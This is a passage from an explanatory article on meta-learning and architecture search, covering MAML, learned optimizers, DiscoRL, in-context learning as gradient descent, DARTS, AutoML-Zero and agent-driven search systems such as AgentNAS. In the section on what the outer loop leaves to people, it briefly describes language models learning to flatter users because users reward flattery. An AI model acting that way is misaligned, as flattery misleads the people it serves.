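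To find this point by gradient descent, the training code must compute how a change in the starting weight affects the result of the inner step. This multiplies each task's gradient by the factor 1 − 0.1a again, and in a large network it requires an extra backward pass. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that skips this extra multiplication and needs less compute. In this example, that version would settle on 0.5, halfway between the two tasks.

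The extra loop doesn't always help enough to justify the added computation. In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) compared MAML with joint training on linear regression, where they could calculate both solutions exactly. They proved that MAML gains substantially only if some tasks are much harder than others, and if the best weights for the hard tasks lie close together and far from those for the easy ones. A task is hard in their sense if gradient descent makes slow progress on it, so the shallow task is the hard one here. If both tasks were equally steep, both methods would choose 0.5. They also cite several studies in which training without an inner loop did as well as MAML at recognising new kinds of images from a few examples.

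In MAML, the programmer writes the gradient step that does the learning, and the outer loop only sets its starting point. Pretraining a language model also supplies a starting point for fine-tuning, but it is a form of joint training, because the training code doesn't score the model on how well it will fine-tune.

### Rules with weights of their own

The outer loop can also learn the rule that changes the weights. The simplest version learns only the step size. If the two tasks above both start from 0.5, the single step size that gives the lowest total loss after one step is about 0.112. But on a new task with a steepness of 20, this step size multiplies the error by 1 − 0.112 × 20, or about −1.25, so each step overshoots and increases the error. The outer loop never tested the step size on a task this steep, so nothing in its training prevented this.

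A learned optimizer replaces the whole formula for the step with a small network. *Learning Gradient Descent* traces the idea to the early 1990s, and *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) also describes how Hochreiter and colleagues trained such a network by gradient descent in 2001. The best-known version is by Andrychowicz and colleagues, in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). At each step, a recurrent network m receives the gradient and its own memory h, and produces a change g and a new memory:

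θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ, where (gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇L(θₜ), hₜ; φ)

A network that took in every gradient at once would be impossibly large. As *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) explains, the same small network, with weights φ, therefore runs separately for each weight of the network it trains. The outer loop trains φ by gradient descent, normally using the loss at many steps because the loss at the last step alone would provide very little training signal.

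People train m as a model, then use it as the algorithm that trains other models. *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016) says that this "blurs the classical distinction between models and algorithms".

The largest attempt so far to learn an optimizer is VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained at Google on a wide range of tasks, from image classifiers to small transformers (*VeLO*, 2022). They compared it with Adam, the most common hand-written optimizer, after tuning Adam's step size. VeLO was at least four times as fast on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. However, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last. Training VeLO itself also took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky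 (2026) put that at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, and reported that VeLO still failed on networks with more than 600 million weights.

The outer loop that produced the Celo2 optimizer took only 4.5 hours on one GPU, using four small image-classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. The resulting rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than anything in those tasks, and matched or beat well-tuned Adam.

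Celo2 seems to work better than VeLO partly because the outer loop learns less. The learned network only proposes a change for each weight. Hand-written code then rescales the proposal to a standard size and multiplies it by a step size, which the user has to tune. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes for each optimizer in their main comparisons. Their previous version also learned how to change the step size during training, and they blame this for its failure on large tasks. In the example with the steepness of 20, a person could have prevented the overshooting by lowering the step size.

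Training on tiny tasks still has limits. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also trained its optimizers on four small image tasks, and they carried over to larger models less well than the best hand-designed optimizers did.

### A reinforcement-learning rule that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning leaves more for an outer loop to discover. A hand-written algorithm determines how an agent should learn from rewards, and also what the agent should predict along the way, such as the total reward that an action will lead to. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a rule, DiscoRL, for which the outer loop settled both. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

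1. Many agents each play their own game. Besides choosing actions, every agent outputs a list of extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. A separate network, the meta-network, reads the agents' actions, rewards and predictions. It produces targets for the action probabilities and for the predictions.
3. Each agent takes gradient steps that move its outputs towards these targets.
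4. The outer loop estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network's weights accordingly.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. As it improves, the extra predictions acquire meanings. Oh and colleagues found that some indicated upcoming large rewards and others how varied the agent's future actions would be.

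They first ran this process on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, averaged 13.86 on those games (leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the results), better than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked for new agents in games not used to discover it, including NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. This is stronger evidence that the rule works generally, because a rule could do well on the 57 Atari games just by suiting them. A later version, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments and did better still. In an earlier DeepMind project, Oh, Hessel and colleagues had learned a rule from much simpler tasks (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020).

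Independent tests of Disco103 have had more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small agents on six tasks and compared it with DQN, a hand-written algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks and Disco103 on two. But these agents learned from short lists of numbers for 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind's learned from images for up to 200 million. The results therefore don't contradict DeepMind's, but they suggest that a discovered rule can lose its advantage in conditions unlike those it was discovered in.

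In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) found that one apparent advantage of Disco103 didn't come from the rule itself. In Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Luo suddenly reversed the effect of the agent's actions. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on Luo's measure. But DQN also learns from stored past experience, much of which was now wrong. When both had stores of the same size, DQN led by 0.090.

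Luo also studied how the rule works, which takes experiments because there is no formula to read. Disco103 keeps a memory that carries over from one update to the next. With the memory intact, agents could learn Catch when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they could learn only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. So the rule needs its memory to work with very small rewards. If a programmer had written the rule, this might have been clear from a line of code that rescales the rewards.

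### Learning while every weight stays fixed

A network can also learn a task without changing any weights. If a recurrent network receives an example at every step, along with the correct answer to the previous example, it can build up information about the task in its state. The outer loop sets the weights by training on many tasks, and these weights determine how the state changes. The networks that Hochreiter and colleagues trained in 2001 worked this way.

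In 2016, two groups used the same idea for reinforcement learning, one of them under the name RL². *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes a later agent of this type, which uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 board. The agent gains a point for each red tile and loses one for each blue tile. Its last action and reward are part of its next input, so finding a red tile can change where it looks next, even though its weights haven't changed. Finn and colleagues reported that MAML did better than recurrent learners at classifying images from a few examples. They also pointed out that engineers can take more gradient steps if the first few aren't enough.

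Large language models can get better at a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Given "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", a good model will continue with 12. Nobody has to design an outer loop for this. The training code only scores predictions of the next piece of text, but documents often contain patterns that start early and continue later. A model that picks up these patterns from the earlier text makes better predictions, so ordinary training favours weights that can do this.

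### One gradient step inside an attention layer

One proposal is that those weights carry out gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform a gradient step on the examples in its input.

Take the model y = wx, with w starting at 0, and N examples. The loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

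At w = 0, its slope is −(1/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ. One gradient step with step size η (eta) therefore gives w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

In an attention layer, each example supplies a key and a value, and the new input supplies a query. The layer multiplies each key by the query to measure how well they match, and uses the results to weight the values. Linear attention skips the usual step of converting the matches into shares and adds up value × key × query. If the layer's weights make each key equal to xᵢ, each value equal to yᵢ and the query equal to x, and scale the sum by η/N, the layer computes exactly the formula above.

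With the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and a step size of 0.4, the scale is the step size divided by the number of examples, 0.4/2 = 0.2. Gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, so the answer for 4 is 12. The attention layer multiplies each example input by 4 to get match scores of 4 and 8. It then adds 4 × 3 and 8 × 6 to get 60 and multiplies by 0.2, which gives the same answer, 12, without storing w.

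It also makes the same mistakes. Given 1 → 3 and 3 → 9, both methods output 24, because a step size of 0.4 is too large for these examples.

More layers can take more gradient steps. Besides answering the query, a layer can subtract the current w's prediction from each example's answer. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on the original examples gives w = 0.75, which leaves 2.25 of the 3 and 4.5 of the 6. The next layer applies the same formula to these remainders and gets 0.5625, exactly the amount a second gradient step would add to w.

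So far this result only shows what the network can compute, but von Oswald and colleagues also tested what training finds. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, each with ten examples, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best possible step size. Both methods also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones derived by hand so closely that averaging the two sets didn't affect the loss.

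Training had therefore produced gradient descent inside the network, although nobody had programmed it or scored the network for using it. The researchers call such networks mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that search for outputs that score well on an objective of their own. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and were well described by a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

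The match is weaker for standard attention. A single attention head (one of the units that do the matching) couldn't equal a gradient step in these tests. Two heads came closer because they learned to cancel most of the error that the conversion into shares causes. All these results come from small networks trained only on regression.

### Do language models use gradient descent?

A language model trains on ordinary text, so it could learn quite a different algorithm. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that earlier studies had confused the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent with the claim that the weights of real language models do so.

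Shen and colleagues' best evidence against the second claim is that the language model LLaMA-7B changed its predictions when they gave it the same eight examples in ten different orders. An ordinary gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, and the same is true of the formula for linear attention. The result therefore rules out an exact match with a step that uses all the examples at once. It doesn't rule out a method that takes a step after each example, because the outcome of that method would also depend on the order.

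They also noted that more than 99.99% of the entries in two of von Oswald's hand-derived matrices are zero, while LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This argument is weaker because only the product of those two matrices affects the result, and many pairs with fewer zeros have the same product.

A newer account compares the context to a change in the weights. In Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), *Learning without training*, the authors consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W. Without the context, attention passes on a list of numbers a, and the context changes this list to a + δ. W would give the same result if the list had stayed at a and the weights had become

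W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Like a ROME edit, this change is rank-one. For example, if W is (2, 5) and the context changes the list from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0.6), the output is 5. The weights (2.32, 5.24) would also have given 5 for the original list.

The equation is exact, but the model doesn't edit itself. The computer never calculates the new weights, which would have to be different for each token. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the context one token at a time is equivalent to a series of gradient steps on W. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions to W has this form if you choose the loss to fit. The equivalence would hold even for an untrained network with random weights. They show that the loss measures the error on the examples, but only for special cases, such as linear attention with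 suitable weights.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the comparison to prompts that contain earlier attempts and their scores. It proves that attention can imitate a standard reinforcement-learning update here, but again the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

Experiments that switch off parts of language models give more direct evidence, which points to other mechanisms. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off all such heads while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number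 of other heads had little effect.

Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's worked examples have in common. They seem to matter more than induction heads when a prompt contains a few such examples. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt performance on these prompts more than removing induction heads did. Induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

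These mechanisms could work alongside something like gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and answers in separate tokens, the first layer learned to copy each answer next to its input, and the second layer then performed the gradient step. But many everyday prompts don't require a model to fit anything new. If a prompt lists "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", a model that already knows the capitals only has to recognise that the task is to name them. It can't do this with a random regression task, because it has no stored answer to look up. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a similar theory, in which the model averages over the hypotheses consistent with its context.

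Gradient descent is a well-supported explanation of how small networks trained on regression learn in context. For language models, there is better evidence for copying and task recognition, and the mechanism may well vary with the prompt.

### What the outer loop leaves to people

All these methods involve learning on a new task, but they differ in what that learning changes and what determines the change:

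| Method | What changes on a new task | What determines the change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The network's weights | A hand-written gradient step and the new examples | The architecture and the update rule |
| Learned optimizer | The network's weights and the optimizer's memory | The optimizer's trained weights and the gradients | The optimizer's weights and both architectures |
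| DiscoRL | The agent's weights and the rule's memory | The meta-network's targets, followed by gradient steps towards them | The meta-network's weights and both architectures |
| In-context learning | The numbers that the network computes from its input | The network's trained weights and the examples in the input | All the weights and the architecture |

In every row except the first, at least part of the learning algorithm is in trained weights. This makes training more like programming, because it produces a procedure that people can reuse on tasks it wasn't trained on. Disco103 replaces an algorithm that researchers used to write by hand, and others can download it to train their own agents.

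But people wrote the outer loop in each case, and it can find only what their design allows. Lehman thinks DiscoRL's main advance is a new way for a network to express a learning rule. The range of possible rules was wide enough to include good new ones but narrow enough to search. Someone would have to widen that range before the search could find a radically different kind of reinforcement learning. Lehman also doubts that a long series of small improvements will lead to endless innovation, and suggests that language models that write code for new algorithms could explore more freely.

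People also choose the tasks, but can automate some of this work. Gaspard tried to replace human-designed games with random ones, in which untrained networks determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. A learning rule trained on 16 of these games did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including the six that people had designed, though DQN still beat it on most of them. Gaspard still chose what kind of networks would generate the games, gave part of the reward for following a fixed strategy, and kept only games that a standard algorithm could learn.

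Scoring is the hardest part to automate, because the outer loop needs a score to compare ways of learning. DiscoRL takes the rewards in its games as given. Lehman notes that for complex real-world tasks, nobody knows how to design a reward that reliably captures what people want. His example is language models that flatter users because users reward flattery. A better learning rule wouldn't solve this problem, and might help an agent learn to flatter even faster.

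## Is searching for a network's architecture a form of programming?

The tripling network needed a second ReLU unit, which training could never add. In neural architecture search, a program makes such changes by trying different architectures. Like meta-learning, the search usually has an outer loop around ordinary training, but here the outer loop changes the architecture. Programmers normally write the architecture as code, so the search seems to do part of a programmer's job.

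Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide an architecture search system into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can reach, the search method picks which of them to try, and the evaluation method scores each one.

For the tripling task, the search space could be networks with one to four ReLU units. The search method could try all four sizes, and the score could be the error on new numbers after training. The one-unit network would fail. The two-unit network can succeed, but in half of all random starts both units respond only to numbers of the same sign, and training gets stuck. A search that trained each network only once could therefore reject an architecture that works. The simplest solution, a single weight with no ReLU, isn't in this search space, so no search method would find it.

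### A network that picks from a menu

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to design others. Their controller, a small recurrent network, specifies an image classifier one choice at a time. For each layer, it selects the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That makes 64 combinations per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

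Ordinary code then builds the network, trains it and measures its accuracy on held-out images. This accuracy has no slope with respect to a choice such as "3 or 5", so backpropagation can't improve the choice directly. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning instead. If R is the reward, calculated from the accuracy, and b is a running average of earlier results, the controller's weights move in the direction

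(R − b) Σ ∇ log P(choice | earlier choices)

If b is 0.80, a network that scores 0.85 makes all the choices that produced it more likely, and one that scores 0.75 makes them less likely. A single result can't show which choices helped, so the controller needs a great many results.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the duration as two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days, while another survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days, or twice as much. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar design, but another hand-designed network in the same comparison misclassified only 3.46%.

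Zoph and Le noted parallels with program synthesis, and their controller does produce a description that a computer turns into a working network. But the controller can only choose from options that people set in advance. It can't specify a filter four units wide, because that width wasn't one of the options, and it can't add a new operation.

### Growing networks by evolution

Evolutionary search is older. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, which starts with very small networks and randomly alters a weight, adds a connection, or splits a connection in two by putting a new unit in the middle. The networks that do best on the task produce the next generation. NEAT sets the weights and the structure together, without gradients, and its networks can keep growing.

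Later systems trained the weights with gradient descent and used evolution only to arrange modern building blocks. In one common version, called regularized evolution, the search repeatedly picks a few candidates at random, copies the best one with a small change, and removes the oldest candidate. It works well but needs a lot of computation. Evolving one 2018 image classifier took 3,150 GPU-days, while a search using a successor to Zoph and Le's method took 2,000.

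### Turning a choice of code into a choice of numbers

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, cut the cost to a few GPU-days by making the choice of architecture something that gradient descent can adjust. Suppose a designer has to choose between passing a number through unchanged (the identity) and applying ReLU. DARTS writes both options into the code and mixes them:

```
y = x                            # one architecture
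y = relu(x)                      # another
y = p * x + (1 - p) * relu(x)    # DARTS: a mixture of both
```

In general, each operation o has an adjustable number α, and the mixture is

y = Σ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

The second formula, called softmax, turns the α values into positive shares that add up to 1.

Suppose both α values start at 0, so each operation has a share of 0.5. The input is −2 and the target is also −2. The identity returns −2 and ReLU returns 0, so the mixture returns −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope with respect to the output is −1 − (−2) = 1. The slope for each α is this number times the operation's share, times the difference between the operation's result and the mixture's:

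- **Identity:** 1 × 0.5 × (−2 − (−1)) = −0.5
- **ReLU:** 1 × 0.5 × (0 − (−1)) = 0.5

A gradient step with a step size of 1 therefore raises the identity's α to 0.5 and lowers ReLU's to −0.5. The shares become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output moves to −1.46. More steps would keep shifting the mixture towards the identity. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest α, and the code becomes `y = x`.

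Gradient descent has now chosen between two lines of code, but a programmer had to write both first. The code stays fixed during the search. The α values are weights like any others, except that DARTS adjusts them on held-out data. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the α values and the ordinary weights on the same data, the resulting networks had errors of 3.56% to 4.16% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 3.29% from a simple random search. Adjusting the α values on held-out data gave an error of 2.76%, after a search that took four GPU-days.

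### What the final choice throws away

Now suppose the target for −2 is −1 and the target for 2 is 2. The equal mixture fits both examples perfectly, but DARTS can keep only one operation in the final architecture. For an input of −2, the identity returns −2 and ReLU returns 0, so either choice is wrong by 1.

Large networks have the same problem at every connection. In *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020), a DARTS mixture classified 87.87% of held-out CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the researchers kept only the strongest operations and connections, without changing their weights, accuracy fell to 10.34%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. DARTS normally discards these weights and trains the chosen network from scratch, so the final network can still be very good. But the drop means that a mixture's high accuracy is weak evidence that any particular network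 inside it is good.

The shares can also be too close to support a choice. *Fair DARTS* (2019) reports a connection where the top three operations had shares of 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170. Even an operation with a clearly larger share may not be the best one. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) measured the network's accuracy with each operation alone, and the resulting ranking often differed from the ranking by α.

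One remedy, used in *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search*, is to add the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p, to the loss. With two operations, this is 0.69 when the shares are equal and 0 when one operation has everything, so the penalty pushes the shares toward one operation before the final choice, while the other weights can still adapt.

### Random search comes close

Search methods that are good at designing networks should clearly beat picking architectures at random. Li and Talwalkar tested this in the search space that DARTS uses, with two random methods. The first trained many architectures briefly, then gave more training to the promising ones. The second used weight sharing, where all candidates use parts of one set of trained weights, so each can be scored without training it separately.

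They compared the results on Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling test. The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| How people found the architecture | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Design by hand (an LSTM with an improved output layer) | 54.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's own run | 55.9 |
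| ENAS (reinforcement learning with weight sharing), published result | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing, other random seeds | 56.5 |

On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS and 2.76% for DARTS. Two runs of the same random method differed from each other by more than the better run differed from DARTS, so the ranking near the top means little.

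Random search still scores hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar's results raise doubts about how much a cleverer way of picking candidates adds. In these search spaces, most candidates already consist of good parts in a sensible arrangement. People had chosen the operations, limited the connections, and decided to search for one small block for the finished network to use, repeated many times in image classifiers. So they had done much of the design before the search began. Liu and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from their own random baseline, although DARTS beat it.

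### Behaviour stored in structure

Even a very good architecture from these searches is useless until it is trained. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for architectures that work without training. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried six values between −2 and 2, and scored the network by its average performance and its size. They took the structural changes in their search from NEAT and added the option of changing a unit's activation function.

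Suppose, for example, that a network should output 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Its input passes through two connections in a row, and a final unit outputs 1 if the result is above zero. If both connections have the same weight w, the input is multiplied by w², which is positive whether w is 1.5 or −0.7. The network is right for every w except zero, so the solution is in the structure. But if the two weights are random and independent, their product is negative half the time, and the network gets every answer wrong.

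Gaier and Ha found the same pattern on harder tasks. In one of them, a controller has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it:

| Weights | Network from the search | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| A different random weight for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random weight for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single weight for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| Separately trained weights | 932 | 918 |

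When all connections share one weight, the conventional network almost never succeeds, while the network found by the search can swing the pole up and balance it. Its structure usefully relates the cart's position to the pole's movement. Training still improves performance a lot, and afterward the two networks are about equally good. The method reached about 92% accuracy on handwritten digits.

Under the test that AdderBoard uses for its tiny adders, these networks would count as code, because changing their one shared weight can't make them do a different task. They are an extreme case, however. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) took a less extreme approach, giving each connection in a standard architecture its own random weight and then learning which connections to keep. The remaining network worked without any change to its weights. It depends on those particular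 random weights, so neither the structure nor the weights would be enough alone.

### Evolving the learning program

All these searches leave the learning algorithm to people or do without one. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve the whole algorithm, including how it learns, as a program. Each candidate has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer, and Learn runs once the correct answer is available. All three start empty, and the search can fill them from a set of 65 basic operations, roughly those taught by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

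A simple program of this kind could look like this, where names starting with `s` are single numbers and names starting with `v` are lists:

```
def Setup():
    s2 = 0.1             # step size
def Predict():
    s1 = dot(v0, v1)     # v0 is the input, v1 the weights
def Learn():
    s3 = s0 - s1         # correct answer minus prediction
    s3 = s3 * s2
    v2 = v0 * s3
    v1 = v1 + v2         # new weights
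```

This is gradient descent for a linear model. If the model has one weight, starting at 0, and the example has input 2 and target 6, the first prediction is 0 and the error is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 6 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, and the next prediction is 2.4. Changing `s0 - s1` to `s1 - s0` would move the weight in the wrong direction at every step. Most random edits are at least this harmful, and Real and colleagues estimated that even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in 10¹².

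Random search fails here, although it did well in the DARTS search space. Real and colleagues used regularized evolution, whose mutations insert or remove an instruction, change one of its arguments, or replace a whole function with random instructions. Because the tasks were small, each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The system also compared the programs' predictions on a few examples to avoid testing programs that looked different but did the same thing.

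An evolutionary search that started from nothing found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On simplified image tasks, it then found programs that used known techniques, such as averaging the weights over time, and beat such a network. When training data was scarce, it found something like dropout, a standard technique that adds noise to prevent memorisation.

AutoML-Zero produces a learning algorithm as a list of instructions, while a learned optimizer such as VeLO contains one as weights that people have to study by experiment. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) includes a program from the same search space as AutoML-Zero's, and a reader can see where the program fills two layers with random weights and sets the learning rate to 4.1. No person wrote this program, though people wrote the operations, the three-function layout and the loop that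 runs and scores each program.

### Language models that write the edits

Most random edits produce programs that can't work, so testing them is wasted effort. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its edits are much more likely to run and do something useful.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs and uses Gemini models to edit them. The user marks the parts of the code that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's algorithm from 1969 needs. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini's architecture stayed the same, because the edit only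 changed how the chips carry out the arithmetic.

ASI-Arch applied a similar loop to architectures in July 2025. Its language-model agents proposed new forms of linear attention, wrote the code, trained small models and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, its creators, mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported 106 architectures that beat human-designed baselines. Many researchers found the paper's title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, absurdly overblown. The gains were small and may not carry over to larger models. Part of each architecture's score came from a language model's rating of its design. The best architectures relied mostly on familiar components such as gates and convolutions.

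In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system. A coding agent edits one file, which contains a small language model's architecture, optimizer and training loop. It trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls. The data preparation and scoring code is in another file, which the agent may not edit. Karpathy ran it for about two days on nanochat, which he had already tuned by hand. About 20 of the roughly 700 changes helped, and together those 20 cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

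That is an 11% gain over an expert's own code, which is more convincing than beating a weak baseline. But many of the changes adjusted numbers, such as optimizer settings, that an ordinary search could have tuned. Others corrected the code, for example by adding a multiplier whose absence had left the model's attention too spread out. The agent could make these corrections because it could edit the whole file, whereas a conventional search would have needed someone to suspect the fault and include the multiplier among the options.

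### A language model that builds the menu

The two approaches can also work together. In July 2026, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, presented AgentNAS, in which a language model writes the search space and a conventional method searches it:

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines the data and writes complete architectures. The system trains up to 160 of them briefly, reports the scores back to the model, and picks the best as a seed.
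2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each.
3. Regularized evolution tests up to 160 combinations of these modules.

AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from recognising images to predicting the results of chess games. The language model's seed designs alone beat them on 10, so most of this success came from those designs.

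The third step helps less reliably than the main results suggest. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, it lowered the error from 45.08% to 38.71% in the main run, but over ten runs the average fell only from 47.42% to 45.21%. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each. The search produced a statistically significant improvement on three of them, and the average error rose slightly on the other three.

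When the search works, it seems to find improvements that the language model misses. For the chess task, Sonnet had designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece and a gate in every branch. The search removed these gates and put a single gate where the branches meet. A language model could have written this too, but it tends to propose each architecture as a new design and doesn't systematically test how the parts combine. On several tasks, once the language model's designs had stopped improving, switching to conventional search worked better than asking for more designs.

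The search space again mattered more than the search method. Random search and evolution each won on three of six tasks. On a task with tiled images, random search had an error of 11.28% after testing 160 candidates in the space the language model had built. In einspace, an older search space that assembles networks from basic operations, the best of 1,000 random candidates had an error of 69.10%. Some of that difference comes from AgentNAS's better training settings. With einspace's settings, the final AgentNAS network for this task had an error of 17.99% instead of 8.48%, still below einspace's best of 37.24%.

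Li and Talwalkar's results suggested that people did much of the design when they built the search space. In AgentNAS, a language model builds the search space instead, sometimes badly. For a physics task, every alternative Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same basic operation, so the search had no useful options. Claude Opus 4.6 included a different operation, and the search picked it and improved on the seed architecture. Weaker models sometimes couldn't build a usable search space.

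### Do language models repeat familiar designs?

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) argues that a language model that learned from published code may keep proposing published ideas. In response, it introduces LLMasTool, a system that collects more than 1,400 modules from existing code libraries and represents each architecture as a tree of modules and settings. An algorithm largely decides what kind of change to make and where, and the language model fills in the rest.

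They compared several versions on an image task, starting from an architecture with 24.21% accuracy after one pass through the data. When a language model freely rewrote the code, the best of 100 architectures reached 28.62%. When it chose edits to the tree instead, the best reached 33.44%, and the full system reached 40.78%. In a separate test, the system could only swap modules. It reached 29.98% when the language model decided where to make a swap and chose the new module from eight random ones, compared with 35.58% when both decisions were random.

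Yoshimura and colleagues say that free code generation often produced familiar patterns and then stalled. These accuracies fit that explanation but are indirect evidence, because they don't measure how similar the architectures were. The language model was also small, with 8 billion weights, and the version that rewrote code received little more than a request to improve the architecture. A version of the model with 32 billion weights did no better in the full system, but that system leaves the model few decisions, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger model could design freely. AgentNAS's strong seeds suggest that a better model with regular feedback can get much further before it stalls.

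LLMasTool doesn't escape familiar designs either, since people wrote all the modules in its library. It mainly combines them in less familiar ways.

### Writing code or selecting it?

A system can use a language model to search for architectures without writing code. In *LM-Searcher* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model receives architectures only as strings of digits. In one search space, a string such as 333123 represents six connections, and each digit selects one of five operations, so there are just 15,625 possible strings. The model receives the scores of earlier strings and picks the most promising of ten random new ones, which it could do without any information about neural networks.

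A system that writes complete source code may still only be selecting from a set of options. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a language model wrote whole network programs, but the search covered only the layer widths. Of 220 programs, 200 failed the checks, often because a new width no longer matched the next layer. The best valid network reached 31.1% accuracy after one pass through the data, up from 25.0% for the best one at the start. For this task, a list of widths and a short script to keep them consistent would have avoided most of the failures.

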